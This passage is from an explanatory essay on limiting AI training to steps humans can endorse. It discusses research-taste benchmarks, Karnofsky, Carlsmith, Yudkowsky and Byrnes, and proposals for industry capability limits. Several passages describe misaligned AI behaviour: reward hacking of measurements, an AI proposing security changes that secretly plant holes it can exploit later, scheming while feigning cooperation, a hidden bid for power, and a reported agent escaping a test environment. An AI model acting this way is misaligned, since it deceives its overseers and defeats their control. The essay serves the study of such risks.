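The discussions also showed where help might be useful. In 17 per cent of disagreements, the main cause was a misreading of the proposal, which a critic could point out immediately. In another 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations, such as how widely a technique would work. An argument might narrow those disagreements, but settling them would often take an experiment. In a further 21 per cent, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently, so there may have been no single right answer.

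*TASTE* measures whether a model agrees with experts, not whether the projects would succeed. If the experts underrated a good proposal, a model that recognised its value would score lower. A low score therefore shows only that a model is a poor substitute for these particular experts, and the benchmark can't show where human judgement limits what AI can do.

A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The commenter also pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. The results therefore reflect fairly quick judgements, and evaluators with much more time and help might do far better.

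### Research with results to learn from

Models do much better at research when they can see the results of their experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. For each problem, the model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. Every model worked with the same coding agent, so differences in performance came from how the models chose and interpreted experiments rather than programming skill.

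The benchmark measures how much computing a researcher's experiments need to reach a given score. At least two human experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt was used as the standard for comparison. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as theirs.

The two benchmarks tested different models on different tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. But the gap fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, since feedback in *TasteVal* is quick and reliable. The gap also doesn't show that an AI must learn from rewards for results, because the models used results to choose their next experiment, which step-only training permits.

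An evaluator could use the same ability to run a small pilot study before scoring a proposal. Suppose an AI proposes a strange way to train a large model. The evaluator could try it on a tiny model overnight and approve the full project if the trial went well. Such pilots would let through some good ideas that nobody could recognise as good on paper. They would also reward methods that exploit a fault in the pilot's measurements, much as simulated results brought back the hack in the loan experiment.

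### Help or persuasion

AI help works best in these experiments when it directs the judge to something the judge can check, such as a bug, a gap in a proof or a line in a story. The results are less convincing when the judge has to weigh up a whole position or research plan. Most of the tests measure whether help exposes bad work. Exposing bad work makes approval safer, but to raise the limit on what the AI can do, evaluators have to approve good steps they would otherwise have rejected, without approving more bad ones.

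A better test could build on deception chess. One reader of the first game's report suggested using a single move whose value strong players agree on but weak players can't see. Researchers could collect 100 surprising Go moves that strong programs rate as good and 100 equally surprising ones they rate as bad. Amateurs would judge each move without help, then after hearing one adviser argue for it, and then after hearing a debate.

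Suppose the amateurs approve 20 of the good moves and 10 of the bad ones without a debate. If they approve 70 good moves and 15 bad ones after a debate, the debate has raised the limit on what an AI trained on their approval can do. If they approve 70 good moves and 60 bad ones, it has mostly made them easier to persuade. Counting only the good moves would make the two results look the same.

The rules would have to stop the advisers from playing each game to the end. Otherwise the amateurs could count the score, which the supervisor of a company or a research project can't do. Researchers could run a similar test on old research proposals whose results are now known, choosing ones that experts originally disagreed about. Neither the evaluators nor the models could have read about the proposed projects before, because anyone who remembered the result would be judging with hindsight.

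## Would endorsable capability be enough to reduce the risk?

Suppose better evaluation raises the limit on what AI can do but doesn't remove it, so some excellent steps stay out of reach. This matters for safety only if reducing the risk from AI depends on those steps. A hospital that can't hire the world's best surgeon can still save most of its patients if it has enough good ones.

### What remains below the ceiling

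AI trained only on steps people can endorse would still have the advantages of speed and scale. Suppose a safety team has 50 researchers who each work eight hours a day, and a developer runs 5,000 copies of an equally capable AI around the clock. The copies would work 300 times as many hours. If the work could be split up, they could do a year of the team's thinking in little more than a day, although experiments would take as long as before.

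An AI trained only on steps people can endorse would also keep its breadth of knowledge. It can know metallurgy, statistics and contract law, and a specialist in each field could approve the steps that belong to that field. It could still produce new ideas, as long as it could explain them. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, for example, combined techniques specialists already used, in a way that none of them had managed.

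These gains are limited by how quickly people can check the work. Step-only training requires human judgements only during training, so a finished system can work without waiting for approval. But developers would probably want people to check safety work before relying on it. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, the 50 researchers can approve at most ten times their former output, however many copies of the system are running.

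### Karnofsky's case for limited systems

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, imagines a company, Magma, that expects to be able within a year to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Magma's AI might take control away from people, but if Magma holds back, a less careful company may build one anyway. Karnofsky concludes that Magma should try to reduce the chance that others cause a catastrophe, without causing one itself.

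That aim doesn't obviously require genius. Magma's AI could repair security holes before hostile systems exploit them, speed up alignment research, or help governments enforce an agreement on AI. Karnofsky suggests trying deliberately limited systems for some of this work. One kind would write plans and learn only from people's approval of them, so it could cheat only by influencing the person who reads the plan. Magma could guard against that influence much more easily than it could guard everything a plan might affect.

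Karnofsky doesn't think it very likely that limited systems would be enough by themselves. For defence, he wants Magma's safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, to be at least as powerful in total as the unsafe systems that others deploy. Because the total matters, many modest systems could make up for one brilliant opponent, though Magma would need more of them each time the opponent improved.

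### Security and testing

A system like this is unusually well suited to securing software. Suppose an AI reports a security flaw in a web server and supplies an input that crashes the server. An engineer can run the input on a copy of the server to confirm the crash. Nobody has to understand how the AI found the flaw, so the whole search can count as one step, with the report as its result.

Running the input lets the AI learn a little from results, and it could learn to exploit a faulty test, but a crash on an isolated copy is fairly hard to fake. Repairs are harder to judge, because a repair has to close one hole without opening another. An evaluator would endorse every improvement in a bad case Karnofsky describes, where a very capable AI suggests security changes that look clearly good but create holes it can use later.

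Testing other AI systems has the same asymmetry. An input that makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions is proof of a flaw, but if the AI doing the testing reports finding nothing, the evaluator can't easily tell whether it searched well.

Karnofsky proposes random audits, in which people and AI systems examine a piece of apparently good work with perhaps 100 times the normal effort. Suppose one in 200 approved pieces has a hidden, serious flaw and an audit always finds it. Auditing 100 pieces would turn up at least one flaw about 39 per cent of the time, and auditing 300 about 78 per cent of the time. But 100 audits would take as much effort as 10,000 ordinary checks. An AI developer might reasonably spend that much effort on code that guards its most capable model, but not on everything.

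### Alignment research that experiments can test

The most important use is probably alignment research, and people disagree about how much of that research humans can judge. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) sets a target he calls an alignment MVP ("minimum viable product"), which is AI that safely does every mental task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such an AI would give developers work at least as good as people could have produced, and much faster.

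Limiting an AI to steps people can endorse is less worrying if the goal is to solve the alignment problem. If human researchers could eventually solve it unaided, they must be able to recognise good work when they or their colleagues produce it. An AI trained on their approval could then learn to produce that work. Carlsmith notes, however, that researchers usually have good reason to believe a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and they might not have such a reason with an AI. They would then need to examine the work more closely.

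He doubts that help from AI would extend an evaluator's judgement indefinitely. A huge team of average online workers would probably fail to assess a new piece of string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. Human physicists might be just as unable to assess superhuman string theory. Research at the level of the best human researchers should be much easier to judge.

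Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work can be measured with a number, such as how often a model lies. Ordinary science has fuzzier standards, but experiments and mathematics eventually settle many disputes. In what he calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Examples in alignment include working out how an AI might cause a disaster, or making the overall case that a system is safe. People have a weak record of judging such work, and in philosophy and politics they go on disagreeing for centuries.

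Carlsmith's plan is to automate the testable research first. AI researchers could then run large numbers of experiments on debate and other methods that help with evaluation, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If those methods improved, people could use them to judge conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that reaching an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

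Carlsmith's optimism about testable research depends on results, though. A fall in how often a model lies is a result, and people judge experiments well largely because they can see what happened. Under step-only training, the evaluator has to score a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, and the models in *TASTE* were poor at matching researchers' judgements of this kind. The evaluator can still read the results before scoring the AI's interpretation of them, and may notice a wrong conclusion even if they couldn't say whether the experiment was worth running.

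In conceptual research there are usually no results to reward, so a developer who gives up outcome supervision there loses very little. The ceiling therefore limits capability most in the research that people can evaluate best. This suggests rewarding results where a sound measurement exists and using approval elsewhere. But one general-purpose model would probably do both kinds of work, and habits it learned from trying to score well on measurements could carry over to the work trained on approval.

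Step-only training might also help with what Carlsmith calls scheming, in which an AI pretends to cooperate while it seeks power. He argues that scheming requires long-term goals, and that an AI can contribute to a long research programme without them. He mentions process supervision and MONA as ways to give an AI shorter-term aims. If an AI might still be scheming, he would use it only for work that people can check thoroughly, and only until they had learned enough to rule scheming out.

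### Whether anything checkable could be decisive

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that no AI could produce anything that would both save the world and be safe to use once people had checked it. He thinks the world needs a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. If people don't already know how to do it, he argues, the AI must know something about the world that they don't, so they won't be able to work out everything its plan would lead to. An AI whose plan they could fully work out would, in his view, be weaker than people in that field.

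This standard is much stricter than endorsement. Doctors approve vaccines without foreseeing all their effects, because trials and an understanding of how vaccines work make disaster unlikely. Yudkowsky asks for more because he thinks checking the AI's plan is like checking a plan from someone as clever as you who is trying to fool you and would hide the harm where you wouldn't look. The comparison is fair if the AI has hostile aims. Step-only training is supposed to make such aims less likely, though it can't rule them out.

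People can sometimes check something they don't understand, as mathematicians did when they used Lean to confirm Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since a theorem does nothing by itself. A proof that a particular operating system has no security holes of a certain kind would come closer to refuting him, because people could install the system. Installing it would make many attacks harder but wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

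Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Carlsmith differ most over whether reducing the risk takes a single decisive act. Karnofsky imagines repeated rounds of defence, each giving Magma time to build something more capable that is still safe. Carlsmith imagines many ordinary findings that add up. Yudkowsky thinks these gains would be too slow or too weak to stop a reckless developer. Neither view has had a real test. If Karnofsky and Carlsmith are right, no single output has to be decisive, and each can be small enough to check. If Yudkowsky is right, a system limited to endorsable steps would leave the main danger in place.

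### Too weak or still too dangerous

Byrnes doubts that a system trained only on approval could do anything significant, mainly because of the bolt supplier and the laser standard. He also doubts that it would be very safe, which matters here because a limit on capability is worth accepting only if it reduces the risk.

Byrnes worries about the thinking within a step. In Karnofsky's version, the AI may think privately for hours before it makes a proposal. Training rewards whatever thinking leads to better proposals, including setting intermediate goals, inventing unfamiliar strategies, predicting how the auditor will react and noticing gaps in its own knowledge. Byrnes points out that an AI would need much the same abilities to make a proposal that was secretly the first move in an irreversible bid for power.

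The AI would also need a motive, and Byrnes expects it to have one. An auditor approves of steps that seem likely to turn out well, so the AI has to predict the future to predict the auditor, and it may come to care about the future it predicts. Training will reinforce this concern as long as it helps the AI pass its audits. The danger comes when the AI meets an opportunity unlike anything in training, because by then it may be too late to correct the AI.

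If developers allowed only a little hidden thinking at each step, Byrnes says he would stop worrying about a sudden betrayal but would doubt that the AI could do much useful work. He thinks a step with enough hidden thinking to be valuable would also have enough to be dangerous.

Karnofsky thinks an AI is noticeably less likely to go wrong in this way than to go wrong because training rewarded results nobody intended. Byrnes comes close to agreeing for transformative AI that came almost entirely from imitating human text, with a minute amount of reinforcement learning. He would mostly accept that such an AI would plan only in ways typical of people, and people don't typically plan a coup against humanity. But he is very sceptical that this kind of training can produce transformative AI.

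The more a model learns from rewards, the more step-only training can improve its safety, but the more ability it will probably lose. A model that learns nearly everything in pretraining loses little ability, but it also needs the protection less.

### The cost of going slower

A developer might decide that a limited system was good enough and still lose to one who accepted no limit. How much this matters depends on how much the limit reduces capability and on who is ahead. Suppose a careful developer leads a reckless one by a year. If the limit slows the careful developer to 90 per cent of its rival's pace, the rival takes ten years to catch up. At half the rival's pace, the lead lasts two years. If Byrnes is right that such systems can do nothing significant, the lead lasts one year. A leader could therefore accept a small loss of capability, but a large one would use up the time that Carlsmith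 wants for safety research.

The loss may be greatest in the research that makes AI more capable. Developers can often score that work with a number, such as how well a model predicts text, so training on results should be effective there. A rival that freely trained on results could improve its models quickly. Carlsmith argues that reward hacking and flattery also undermine this research, so they would slow the rival down, and that every developer has a commercial reason to solve them. He warns that the solutions may come too late, after AI has begun to improve itself very quickly.

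The disadvantage of requiring approval also depends on how much of the work people already review. If engineers at both companies review most code changes anyway, asking them to approve steps may add little delay, although reviewing a change isn't the same as judging every step in it. If one company lets AI make most changes alone, a competitor that requires human approval for everything will be at a much greater disadvantage.

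A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues asked why companies hadn't already adopted MONA if it made useful agents. One of the researchers, who worked at such a company, declined to speculate but said he could suggest improvements to any leading AI developer, even one that cared only about capability. If he is right, the fact that nobody uses a method is weak evidence that it fails.

Farquhar hopes that a coalition might form behind what he calls a satisficing design, which aims for good enough rather than as much as possible. People might support it if they were confident that they could still have the nice things they want from AI, though he calls this a gamble. The coalition would be easiest to build if the limit on capability took away little that ordinary people noticed. Someone who wants a cure for a disease may not mind that it arrives by a route doctors can follow, but a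 general who expects to face an enemy's AI may strongly object to such a limit.

### A limit for every developer

The competitive problem would shrink if every developer accepted a limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

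OpenAI's argument for limits on superintelligence is close to the case for endorsable steps. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

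OpenAI had acted alone before. Constantin reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that it said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful developers don't fall behind.

For a common measure they chose perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed eight days earlier as OpenAI's chief scientist. It describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text with n pieces, its loss is

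L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

and its perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of a quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower numbers mean better prediction. Pachocki published OpenAI's own record, although it gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

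Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but argued that a limit based on loss alone has serious drawbacks, first because loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

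oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives some of the figures. The index in the last column is a measure of a model's general capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that no model's loss may fall below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss, but their capability index rose from 130 to 140.

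According to oaoage, Kaplan also warned that developers could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast losses fall but not the losses themselves. This makes it hard to set one limit for everyone.

His remaining objection is that if developers may not improve pretraining beyond a certain point, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This matters for endorsable steps because reinforcement learning is where developers choose between rewarding results and rewarding approval. A company could respect a limit on pretraining loss and still train on results as hard as it liked, so the limit could encourage the kind of training that step-only methods are meant to avoid.

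A capability limit based on loss would forbid a model with a very low loss even if the model learned only from approval and stayed within what its evaluators endorse. Limiting an AI's capability and limiting what its training may reward are separate policies, and a developer could adopt either one alone.

### Who would check

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Without those details, a careful developer would still have to trust its rivals to respect the limit.

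Some outside inspection has begun. The research organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A rival deciding whether to hold back would therefore have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence that best informed them.

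Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants laws. His principles, as listed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), include giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely.

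Measuring how well people oversee agents is most relevant to the question of endorsable steps, but overseeing a finished agent tells people little about how it was trained. They might watch every action of an agent that had learned entirely from results. Step-only training and ordinary reinforcement learning could differ by only one setting in a large training program.

To confirm that a company used step-only training, an inspector would therefore have to read the training code and check that the company had run it. The inspector would also have to find out where the approval scores came from, because a company could set γ to zero, as the method requires, and still train its evaluator on the results of the system's earlier actions.
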